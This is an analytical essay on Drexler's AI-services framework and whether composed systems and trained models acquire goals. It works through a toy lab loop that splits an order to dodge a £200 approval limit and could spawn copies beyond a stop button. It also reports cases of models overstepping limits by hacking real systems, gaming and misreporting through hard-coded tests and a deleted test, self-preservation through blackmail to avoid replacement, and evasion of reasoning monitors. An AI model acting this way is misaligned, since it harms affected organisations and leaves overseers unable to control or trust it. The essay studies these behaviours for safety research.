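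An orchestrator that makes the final decision can remove the cycle by giving each solvent a single score, because numbers can always be put in order. Suppose it gives each service's first choice 2 points, its second 1 and its third 0, and weights price at 0.4, safety at 0.35 and dissolving power at 0.25. A scores 0.8 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.05, B scores 0.4 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.10, and C scores 0 + 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85. The system now ranks the solvents B, A, C, which none of the three services does.

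The orchestrator doesn't need a formal final say if it sets the order of the votes. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, then C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with C against A makes B the winner. An orchestrator that has the three rankings can therefore choose the winner through a procedure that appears fair.

Drexler is right that capable services need not form a single utility maximiser. His argument suits a market of competing services with nobody in charge, but composed systems built on language models nearly always have an orchestrator. The lack of a utility function is also only mildly reassuring, because a system can pursue a goal without one. A company's directors can prefer factory site A to B, B to C, and C to A in successive votes while the company continues to seek profit.

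Drexler's simpler point, which I find more useful, is that a client of several services can consult one and then its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent. Treating the group as one entity ignores this option. An orchestrator that answers for all the services removes it, unless the client can bypass the orchestrator.

Another argument is that rational parts will tend to merge. In *Why Subagents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. Nobody can exploit this committee the way they could exploit the circular majority, even though it has no single utility function. If one member prefers pepperoni pizza and another prefers mushroom, the committee keeps whichever it already has. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed Singularity Institute), disagreed in a debate he retold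 in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. He expected the members of such a group to make deals until the group became a utility maximiser.

Suppose one proposed change would raise the first member's utility by 10 and reduce the second member's by 1, and a later change would do the reverse. Both fail if the members consider them separately, but if they agree in advance to accept both, each member gains 9. A committee that makes enough of these deals will behave as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth accepted that his earlier model was wrong to allow trades but not contracts.

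Drexler's report partly answers this question by noting that a fixed function cannot negotiate. A service that doesn't remember one decision can't keep an agreement about the next. But if a developer tunes the whole group of services for its combined result, the effect is the same as if the services had made such an agreement.

### A planner, an executor and a monitor

A few lines of ordinary code can make stateless services pursue an outcome together. Suppose a laboratory connects three services. The planner reads a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and writes a plan. The executor receives one step, carries it out and reports the result. The monitor reads the goal and the record, and reports whether the laboratory has reached the goal. Each call is short, and no service retains any memory of a call after it ends.

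```
goal = "5 grams of the compound in the laboratory by noon on Friday"
record = empty
repeat at most 10 times:
    plan = planner(goal, record)
    result = executor(first step of plan)
    add result to record
    if monitor(goal, record) = "reached": stop
```

An imaginary run might go like this:

| Round | First step of the plan | What the executor reports | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 5 grams from the usual supplier | Out of stock until next month | Not reached |
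| 2 | Order 5 grams from another supplier for £320 | Refused; orders above £200 need the manager's approval | Not reached |
| 3 | Place two orders of 2.5 grams for £160 each | Both accepted, with delivery on Thursday | Not reached |
| 4 | Check the post room on Thursday afternoon | Both packets have arrived | Reached |

The laboratory presumably set the £200 limit so that a person would review large purchases, and in round 3 the system bypassed that limit. No service had the job of evading it. The planner wrote a plan that was likely to work given the record, the executor placed two orders that the purchasing software allowed, and the monitor checked only for the compound. Asking the manager would also have been a good plan, but nothing in the code favoured it.

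The planner and the monitor read the goal during each call but don't store it, so between calls it exists only in the first line of the code. The whole system still adapts to reach an outcome. It would pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because it would have bought from the usual supplier if that order had worked.

The loop still differs from the unified agent that Drexler warned about. Anybody can read and change the goal, the budget is ten rounds, and an operator can stop the program between rounds. None of the services needs to keep running to do its job.

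These differences disappear if the executor can access the loop. If it can edit files on the computer that runs the program, a plan could include changing 10 to 1,000, which would be useful after nine failures. The executor could also start a second copy of the program elsewhere, which the operator's stop button would not affect. Reading the goal also tells a person only the intended outcome. Splitting the order first appeared in the plan for round 3, so a person who wanted to prevent it would have had to read that plan before the executor acted on it.

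### Why would anyone wait?

Drexler had a plan in case somebody built a dangerous agent. He expected very capable services to arrive first, and people to use them to prepare, in a stage he called "unopposed preparation". Services would compete to attack and defend simulated worlds. People would then install the defences that worked, with generous safety margins, and watch for physical threats. A superintelligent agent with bad goals would arrive too late to take over.

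In a 2019 online discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, questioned whether capable services would exist for long without agents. He said that as soon as the services were good enough, someone could connect them into an agent or use them to design one. Agents would then appear at nearly the same time as the services, before anyone had prepared. Drexler had argued that agents offer no compelling value, but Dai thought many people would find the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready compelling enough.

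Shah, who did not fully share Drexler's view, tried to defend it. He suggested that an agent would not be much more capable than the services already available, so building one quickly would not let anybody take over. Dai replied that, if so, Drexler would not have needed a special plan for defending against agents.

Shah also argued that known techniques produce systems that optimise over limited periods, and that connecting such systems does not give them a long-term aim. In his example, one service thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another carries out the next step. Dai replied that this planner, asked to cure cancer, might return a plan that causes human extinction and deceives anyone who could prevent it. The one-hour limit on the planner's thinking does not restrict how far its plan reaches.

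Shah conceded that the instrumental goals would still be there, but "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service. He thought they would be easier to deal with there, because people can read a plan and can ask for one that interprets their request sensibly instead of literally. But he admitted that he couldn't really explain this intuition. Dai had already pointed out that somebody in a hurry could leave out the human reader and have the planner write directly for machines.

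Part of their disagreement was about terminology. Shah thought Drexler would not call a planner connected to an executor an "AGI agent", because he reserved the term for an opaque system that developers optimise as a whole towards a long-term goal. Dai cared about what the combination could do, whatever it was called.

Dai was right about how easily people could assemble such a system. ReAct needed little more than six worked examples and a loop, and Drexler conceded in 2023 that general agents were more accessible than he had thought. Drexler has a better reply in another chapter of his report, where he distinguishes an enormous capability from an advantage over everyone else. Someone who builds an agent from services that anybody can rent gains no lead, since defenders can build one too. This reply is reasonable where defenders have actually built one and attacking is not much easier than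 defending. But it describes a contest between attackers and defenders, whereas Drexler's original plan was supposed to provide time to prepare without one.

### Which part contains the intelligence?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the framework with Drexler over several months, argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Soares put the dilemma more bluntly in July 2022, writing that either the separate services fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and are irrelevant, or one of them has enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem. He warned that he was answering an imaginary Drexler and might have misrepresented the real one.

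Ngo used his own essay to explain why some tasks are hard to divide between services. While writing it, he kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revised it as he went, and drew on broad background knowledge. He could not see how one service might do the understanding and another the writing.

Ngo was most concerned about the service that combines the others. To handle arbitrary tasks, it would need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning, and enough time to carry out complicated plans. It has no natural stopping point, unlike a translation service that finishes with each sentence. If it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this service into bounded services too. They would then still disagree about whether a divided system can compete.

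Ngo also noticed that the argument requires each service to perform a specific, known task. If a service can be anything that does useful computation, then each lobe of a human brain is a service, and a human being is a set of services.

Drexler replies to both critics with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Drexler would reject Soares's assumption that a highly intelligent part must contain the whole problem, because a part can be as intelligent as the translator he imagines and still have a small goal. But the thesis implies only that such a part is possible, not that training will produce one.

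The 2026 systems fit Soares's description of where the intelligence goes. In the protein campaigns, for example, Claude directed the small specialised programs. In the laboratory's loop, a developer would probably use the same language model for all three services, with different prompts. If that model tended to treat purchasing rules as obstacles, this could affect both the planner that split the order and the monitor that let it pass.

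The structure still limits what each call can do, since the planner cannot place an order and the executor sees only one step. This reduces the damage from a single bad output but does little about a fault that affects every call. The safety of the whole therefore depends heavily on the model at its centre, much as Soares expected. He also predicted that undivided systems would become dangerous before people working with divided ones could make the world safe, which resembles Dai's worry about timing.

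### A person as the executor

The laboratory could replace the executor with a chemist who reads each plan and decides whether to follow it. The AI would then be what Karnofsky calls a tool AI, but Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that such a tool might become an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anything else they have. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal.

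The plan could be a complicated scheme that gives the AI control as a side effect, or that copies its software into an agent, without openly stating either. It could also have people consult the AI often and always follow its advice. The AI would then act through them, and they would be the executor in the loop.

One critic replied that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create another agent, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. The critic objected that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when somebody asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells.

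Google Maps is safe in this respect because its plans consist only of roads. It cannot suggest that the driver hand over the steering wheel, even if that would save time. A language model's plans can include anything it can put into words, such as "give me the password to the purchasing account". Restricting the set of possible plans therefore answers Armstrong's argument, but the comparison with Google Maps gives little reassurance about planners that write in English. Armstrong acknowledged that he had described a toy case and that finding out how far it generalised would take much more work.

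Drexler's report suggests a different remedy, changing what the developers optimise. Suppose an adviser can recommend plan X, worth 100 to the client, or plan Y, worth 60. If the client rejects the recommended plan, the result is worth nothing.

| Advice | Value if the client follows it | Chance that the client follows it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X, described honestly | 100 | 30% | 30 |
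| Plan X, with its risks hidden | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Plan Y, described honestly | 60 | 90% | 54 |

Developers who optimise the adviser for results maximise the last column, so they will get an adviser that hides the risks. Drexler proposes maximising the value of the advice assuming the client follows it, which is the second column. Hiding the risks then doesn't raise the score, because plan X scores 100 however the adviser describes it. He also proposes that the adviser present several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and let the client choose.

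This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but it does not refute Armstrong. If putting the AI in charge of purchasing would work best once somebody agreed to it, that plan still ranks first in the second column. But the client is more likely to get an honest description of the plan, and can refuse it. How much this protects the client depends on how carefully they read the description and whether they still have a practical alternative to following the advice.

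### Selection among services

Instrumental goals can also appear without a loop or a planner, as Drexler's tropisms do. Customers and developers keep some services and abandon others, and he conceded that this selection favours whatever helps a service last, which can include theft and fraud as well as usefulness.

Suppose two versions of a report-writing service start with equal numbers of customers. One saves its reports in an ordinary format and keeps 80% of its customers each month. The other uses a private format that makes it awkward to leave, and keeps 90%. If neither gains new customers, the second version has (0.9/0.8)^12 ≈ 4.1 times as many as the first after a year, or about 80% of the total. After two years it has 94%. Neither version plans to survive, and perhaps nobody chose the format for this reason, but the services that remain are mostly ones that are hard to get rid of.

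Drexler thought it circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent in order to pursue its tropisms, since only something that is already an agent acts in order to reach a goal. This seems right as long as selection is slow and blind. If a regulator bans private formats, for example, some developer has to stumble on or think of another way to trap customers, because the market as a whole does not search for one.

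But a company could automate this search. One service would produce new versions, another would count returning customers, and a loop would repeatedly select the best version. After a ban, the loop would search for another way to retain customers as readily as the laboratory's loop searched for another supplier. Drexler saw no sharp boundary between maximising something and reacting in ways shaped by blind evolution, and he said in 2023 that AI can evolve fast. His report gives the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. Each conversation is a bounded task, but the objective favours versions that people find hard to stop using.

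Ngo expected the pressure for efficiency to remove people as well. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategy, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep one. The services then merge into a system that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

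The laboratory's program could pursue such a goal if its first line were changed. The monitor would never return "reached", because shareholder value could always be higher, so the run would end only at the limit on rounds. If the owner let the program buy more rounds with its profits, those rounds would bring in money for further rounds. Nearly every good plan would then include acquiring resources, even if each service still kept no memory between calls.

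## Does a more capable central model acquire goals?

The laboratory's program took its goal from the first line of its code, where anyone could read and change it. That keeps people in charge only if the language model behind the planner, the executor and the monitor has no goals of its own. Researchers disagree about whether the training that makes a model more capable also gives it goals.

The dispute is about goals that a model would keep from task to task regardless of its prompt, not about working hard at a goal the prompt assigns.

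### Choosing what to think about

Karnofsky's tool calculates an answer and then displays it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that the calculation itself involves many actions. A network can choose which part of its input to examine, how long to compute, and what to fetch from a memory or a database. During training, it can also choose which examples to study next. A system that learns to make these choices well will think better than one whose designers fixed them in advance. Gwern therefore expects agents to outperform tools at reasoning as well as at acting, for reasons separate from the essay's economic argument.

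Suppose a compound dissolves completely below some concentration and leaves a residue above it, and a chemist wants to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the range. A program that learns from experiments at random concentrations needs roughly a thousand of them. If the program can choose the concentrations, it can test the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeat, which takes ten experiments because 2^10 is 1,024. In toy problems like this one, choosing the experiments reduces the number needed for an error of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

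Real problems are rarely so simple, but Gwern gives many examples from machine learning. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions the records did not contain. Gwern adds that experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so their data contains no examples of how to recover from them.

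The essay also contains a short proof. An agent can refrain from every action except answering questions, and it is then a tool. So if T is the set of strategies open to a tool and A is the set open to an agent, T lies inside A, and

max over π in A of V(π) ≥ max over π in T of V(π),

where V(π) is how well strategy π performs.

This is true of the best possible strategies, but developers get whichever strategy their training finds. Gwern therefore adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train. In addition, V measures only performance at the task. If some strategies in A do better on V by causing damage that V doesn't measure, the larger set is worse for everybody else.

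Yudkowsky claimed that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this claim vague, and Gwern's argument makes it concrete. But the argument only requires goals limited to the task. The program that halves the range needs a criterion for a good experiment only until it finds the threshold. The argument is a good reason to expect capable systems to adapt their behaviour to reach an outcome, but it gives almost no reason to expect them to have goals about what happens after the task.

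### Skill at long tasks

Soares made a stronger claim in 2023, arguing that skill at long tasks goes together with wanting things, in a behaviourist sense of "wanting" that describes only how a system acts. A long task contains obstacles that nobody listed beforehand. To finish it, a system has to repeatedly notice that it has gone off course and find another way to the same result, and an observer will naturally describe this as wanting the result. Soares considered it nearly a contradiction to imagine an AI that succeeds at such tasks without more of this behaviour.

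One critic asked him for falsifiable predictions and offered some. The critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that readers would prefer to a random novel from an American bookshop at least half the time. If so, the critic was 85% confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. The critic expected most of the agency people saw to come from scaffolds that prompted the model to plan, criticise, execute and repeat. Someone else objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and that this was almost the whole disagreement. Another participant pointed out that a calculator remains a tool even inside a larger machine that isn't one, so the answer depends on where one draws the boundary.

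Soares seems right about the behaviour, partly because his definition nearly guarantees it. Claude could not have run protein campaigns for two days without recovering from failures. However, the wanting he describes may end with the task and may be aimed at exactly what the user asked for. His worry about AI also depends on the premise that training can aim that wanting at something else.

*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. On programming tasks, the model sometimes wrote code that just returned the values the tests expected, and users reported that it sometimes hid this code in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked for this. The prompt had asked for a working program, but the model was steering towards passing the tests. The supplement concludes that AIs "tend to get more driven"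 as developers train them to be more effective.

### What outcome-based training rewards

A language model's first training, on text, adjusts its parameters θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the word x_t that actually came next. The earlier words come from a document that somebody else wrote, and the training treats them as fixed. So the model cannot lower its error by steering the text towards something easier to predict, and it gets no credit for anything its predictions might cause. Bereska and Gavves, of the University of Amsterdam, describe models trained this way as simulators, not agents. A simulator can still imitate a character who has goals, and they warn that agents may emerge by accident from such characters, or deliberately through reinforcement learning.

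Reinforcement learning on long tasks instead gives a single reward R(τ) to a whole trajectory τ of actions, and follows the gradient

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) ],

where π_θ(a_t | h_t) is the probability of the action a_t after the history h_t. Because R(τ) multiplies every term in the sum, an action at step 3 becomes more likely if it tends to lead to success at step 200, whether or not it has anything else to recommend it.

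Suppose a coding agent can start a repair at once, or can first obtain wider access to the computer. In the text it learned from, 10% of people got the access first, so a good predictor does so 10% of the time. Now suppose the repair succeeds 30% of the time without the access and 60% of the time with it. The developer lets the model make many attempts, trains it to imitate the successful ones, and repeats the process. The odds of seeking access double in every round. (All these numbers are invented.)

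| Rounds of training | Attempts that begin by seeking access |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 7 | 93% |

The developer never rewarded access. A grader could fail every attempt in which it notices the model taking access without permission. But if it notices this in only a share q of cases, seeking access still succeeds 0.6 × (1 − q) of the time, and training continues to favour it unless q is more than one half.

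The model then has an instrumental goal in its weights, which a developer could not find by reading the prompt. The goal is limited because R covers a single attempt, so access that would help the model only in a later task adds nothing to the reward. Training on two-day tasks favours planning over two days but does not directly reward planning for next year. How far the habit spreads presumably depends on the amount of such training and on the length and variety of the tasks. A habit that is rewarded in many different tasks is more likely to appear in a new one.

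### Training without a struggle to survive

Drexler thinks people expect AI to have goals because every intelligent thing they have met was an animal. In *The Resource Frame* (substantially revised in January 2026), he contrasts animal evolution with AI development. Every animal descends from an unbroken line of organisms that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies all its abilities. Developers select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, and designs and datasets that produce useful systems, and none of this selection depends on whether a particular system stays in operation.

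An organism has to grow, heal, act and reproduce, or its line ends. Much of this is optional for an AI, because a developer can copy a model, improve it from outside and run it only when someone needs it. Drexler accepts that long tasks require lasting knowledge, but a fleet of machines can pool what each has learned without any of them having a self to protect. He compares AI to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. He warns that this kind of selection could produce systems that harm people by giving them what they appear to want, as social media does when its operators optimise it for engagement.

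He also points out that Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals applies to systems that act on final goals, not to every system that can reason about them.

Drexler denies only that survival drives emerge by default from current methods. He says that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. In a note, he allows that reinforcement learning, imitation of people and some designs can all produce goal-directed or even self-preserving behaviour. He calls this contingent agency and thinks developers can deal with it, because it comes from particular choices and not from intelligence itself.

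This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a survival instinct with it, but a weaker one to the argument from outcome-based training, which requires no such instinct. The coding agent in the example seeks access because access helps with repairs, and it would learn to avoid interruptions for the same reason if it had a way to. By 2026, reinforcement learning on long tasks was an ordinary part of making a leading model, so agency that depends on such training may depend on something nearly every developer does. Drexler says that his opponents have to show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs only one design that does not. That is fair if the question is whether such designs are possible, but it doesn't help much in predicting what developers will get.

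In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws on Drexler to separate two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context and belong to a self, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. He writes that if nobody asks a language model for anything, it will sit idle forever. One of his readers replied that agents already pursue goals for an hour or so, and that the length of task they can handle doubles about every seven months. The reply is partly persuasive, because we can't infer how a model will behave during a month-long request from its idleness between requests. Boudry's two categories also don't cover a habit like the coding agent's, which is neither a survival drive nor part of the prompt.

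Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks prediction on fixed data is hard to beat as a way to turn computation into intelligence. He therefore expects large static predictors to supply most of the intelligence inside any agent, though he does not deny that people will build agents or that agents are useful. He described GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a predictor that had taken 99.9% of the computation, with a light adapter that made it a chatbot.

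That proportion comes from a model built before developers trained their systems at length on tool-using tasks. Even where it holds, it only describes where the ability comes from. The small remaining share of training can still determine what the model uses the ability for.

### Goals that anyone can read

Composed systems might avoid the problem by keeping their goals outside the model. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued this in 2023 about what they call language agents. A language agent stores its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in a file, and its scaffold passes them to a language model that does the reasoning. In one experiment, researchers filled a simulated town with such agents. One character started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking neighbours for their votes. Anyone could find the reason for his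 behaviour by reading the file.

Systems trained purely by reinforcement learning have no such file and can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe programs that learned to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. In new mazes with many keys and few chests, the programs collected keys as if keys were valuable in themselves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected a language agent to avoid this mistake because people can tell it in English what keys are for. A later experiment by Arghal and colleagues only partly supports them, since in 17% of runs the small language model they tested still fetched a key that opened nothing.

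The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 10% that people would lose control of advanced AI with catastrophic results, if they build it. He multiplied the probabilities of four steps: 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents made three of these steps less likely. They divided two of the probabilities by ten and halved another, which gave 0.05%. Much smaller reductions gave 1.9%.

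They considered the possibility that the language model has goals of its own, since these reductions depend heavily on it having none. A future model might write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly served some other purpose. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works. Its weights also stay fixed during use, so it could pursue a long scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

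The assumption about ignorance no longer holds, because developers now train models inside scaffolds, and every prompt that describes tools shows that the model's output will lead to actions. The point about memory is stronger, and the new version of the Model Context Protocol strengthens it a little by moving more of the record into text. But a record in text protects people only if it reliably indicates what the model will do.

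### The prompt and the weights

Changing the prompt while keeping the weights, or the reverse, can show how much of a behaviour comes from each. Anthropic did both in September 2026, after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it. The investigators replayed the transcripts of three incidents from various points with altered evidence, to see whether the models would act differently.

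| Model | How it understood its situation | What the replays showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the test | It attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |
| An internal research model | It decided that it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realised it was wrong and stopped | In most replays it carried on |
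| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not | Clearer evidence made little difference; it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous |

Opus 4.7's behaviour depended largely on its instructions as it understood them, while Mythos 5's depended on them much less. Anthropic then tested several models in a simulation of the same kind of situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. The scenario was the same for all three, so the difference must come from the weights.

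The models differed, however, in how recklessly they pursued the task in their prompt. Anthropic found no sign "of goals beyond the assigned task", no coordination between copies and no attempt to conceal evidence. A model that wanted access or resources for their own sake would have had a good opportunity to keep them. So the models got their goal from the prompt, but their readiness to do harm in reaching it came largely from training. This fits the argument about outcome-based training better than the idea that the models have a survival drive or are obedient tools.

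Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. But it was looking for signs of internet access, and such a search would miss a goal that had not yet led to any action. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, although it has given the independent evaluator METR wide access for a separate investigation.

The incidents also bear on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's confidence in readable text. Some of Anthropic's automated monitors read a model's written reasoning after it has acted. A later check found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated and that no real harm was occurring. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

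### Working around restrictions

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of one of its own tools. In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the harm minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

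The laboratory's loop did the same when it split an order to stay under the spending limit. In both cases, the system adapted its actions to reach an assigned outcome but lacked the judgement to recognise that some obstacles are there on purpose. Neither case requires a lasting goal to explain it. Another case is hard to explain by any goal, assigned or lasting. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it had seen someone matching a description near a homicide, and left the name and contact fields blank.

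These reports describe the worst behaviour selected from very large numbers of runs and do not give its frequency. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Rates are lower in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about another 2%. One agent, also aiming at the appearance of a finished task, deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests.

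Safety tests may make models look worse than they are elsewhere. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them worse. Behavior driven by a fixed goal in the weights would not obviously change with such information. The models seem to have acted on their best guess about what somebody wanted from them.

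### Consistent and erratic failures

If a model had a lasting goal that conflicted with its instructions, one would expect its failures to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and approaches 1 if its mistakes are inconsistent.

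The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs that unit tests could check, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were clearly more erratic, though about equally accurate.

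Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more erratic ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

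Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure supports this less firmly than it seems to. Suppose a run scores 1 if the model behaves properly and 0 if it doesn't, and the model misbehaves in a share e of runs, always in the same way. The total error is then e, the squared bias is e², and the variance is e − e². Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is 1 − e. A model that did one particular harmful thing in 1% of runs would therefore score 0.99, or almost completely erratic, even though its misbehaviour never varied. At Mythos 5's rate of 9 runs out of 43, the score would be 0.79.

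This doesn't explain the main finding. The score rose on questions that took longer, although the models made more errors on them, which by this formula should have lowered it. But it does mean that a high score cannot rule out a goal that a model acts on only occasionally. The tasks were also unlikely to reveal one, because a science question gives a model few chances to act on a lasting goal. Hägele and colleagues report seeing no serious mismatch between what their tasks rewarded and what people wanted. They expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve if a developer rewards the wrong thing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of satisfying the tests without solving the problem may be an example.

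One of the safety questions was about being disconnected, and Sonnet 4 answered it differently in nearly every sample. That is some evidence against a stable wish to keep running, at least in what the model wrote when asked.

### Behaviour that goes against the task

Other tests found much more consistent self-preservation. Anthropic placed models in fictional workplaces where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing somebody, and in some scenarios the models did so in up to 96% of runs. Nobody had given them the goal of staying in operation. This is much stronger evidence for goals beyond the task than any of the hacking incidents, though the scenarios were artificial and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

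Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that newer models no longer do it. Drexler had already described this route, which he calls the mimicry channel. A model trained on human writing learns the patterns of beings who want to survive and gain power, and can reproduce them when the context calls for it. He considers such patterns easier to change than a true drive, and Anthropic's success in removing the behaviour from these tests supports him. Until the behaviour is removed, though, a person facing blackmail is no better off if the model is only imitating what it has read.

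In case studies published after the blackmail tests, Anthropic described models that pursued a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, influencing an evaluation or steering a human colleague. These motivations are not obviously useful for the assigned task, so persistence at the task alone does not explain them. They also do not show that a model keeps the same aim across situations, because each could be a response to the story in the model's prompt.

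An experiment from November 2025 comes closest to showing that training itself can produce lasting behaviour. Anthropic's researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments, where it learned to cheat for reward. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. The researchers were studying what happens when a model learns to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. But the new behaviour appeared outside the tasks that had rewarded cheating, so it cannot have come from the prompts for those tasks. To remove it, a developer would have to retrain the model rather than just change an instruction.

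## Can divided roles and human choice keep agency out?

If training can leave unwanted tendencies in a model's weights, a better prompt may not make the model safe. Drexler proposes organising the work so that nobody has to trust any single model. He calls this design an open agency, using "agency" to mean an organisation, as in "space agency". Several models propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose which one to use. Bounded services then carry out the plan in small steps, monitors report on the results, and the planners revise the plan.

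Drexler recommends this for jobs that need many skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He doesn't recommend it for everything, since a single system can play a board game or drive a car well.

### One project from start to finish

The chemist in the earlier examples had a compound of which only 12 milligrams would dissolve in 200 millilitres of water. Suppose the head of the laboratory wants 50 milligrams to dissolve, and has £20,000 and three months. (The chemistry is simplified and the figures are invented.)

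1. Three models from different developers receive the goal, the limits and the relevant papers. Each writes several plans. One plan turns the compound into a salt, one adds a water-attracting group to the molecule, and one mixes the compound with cyclodextrin, a ring-shaped sugar that can hold another molecule inside it.
2. Other models look for faults. One finds that the salt plan needs an acid or a base, and the compound is neither. Another finds that changing the molecule would cost £15,000 and produce a new compound, which the laboratory would have to test from the beginning.
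3. The head reads the plans and the criticism, chooses cyclodextrin, and releases £2,000 for a trial.
4. An ordering service buys the material, a robot mixes the samples, and an instrument measures how much dissolves.
5. A monitor compares the results with the plan and reports that 31 milligrams dissolved and the trial cost £1,700.
6. The planners receive the goal and the new results, and propose what to do next. The head chooses again.

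| Role | Authority | Memory | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | To write plans | None after each call | A fixed amount of computation |
| Critics | To object, but not to change a plan | None after each call | A fixed amount of computation |
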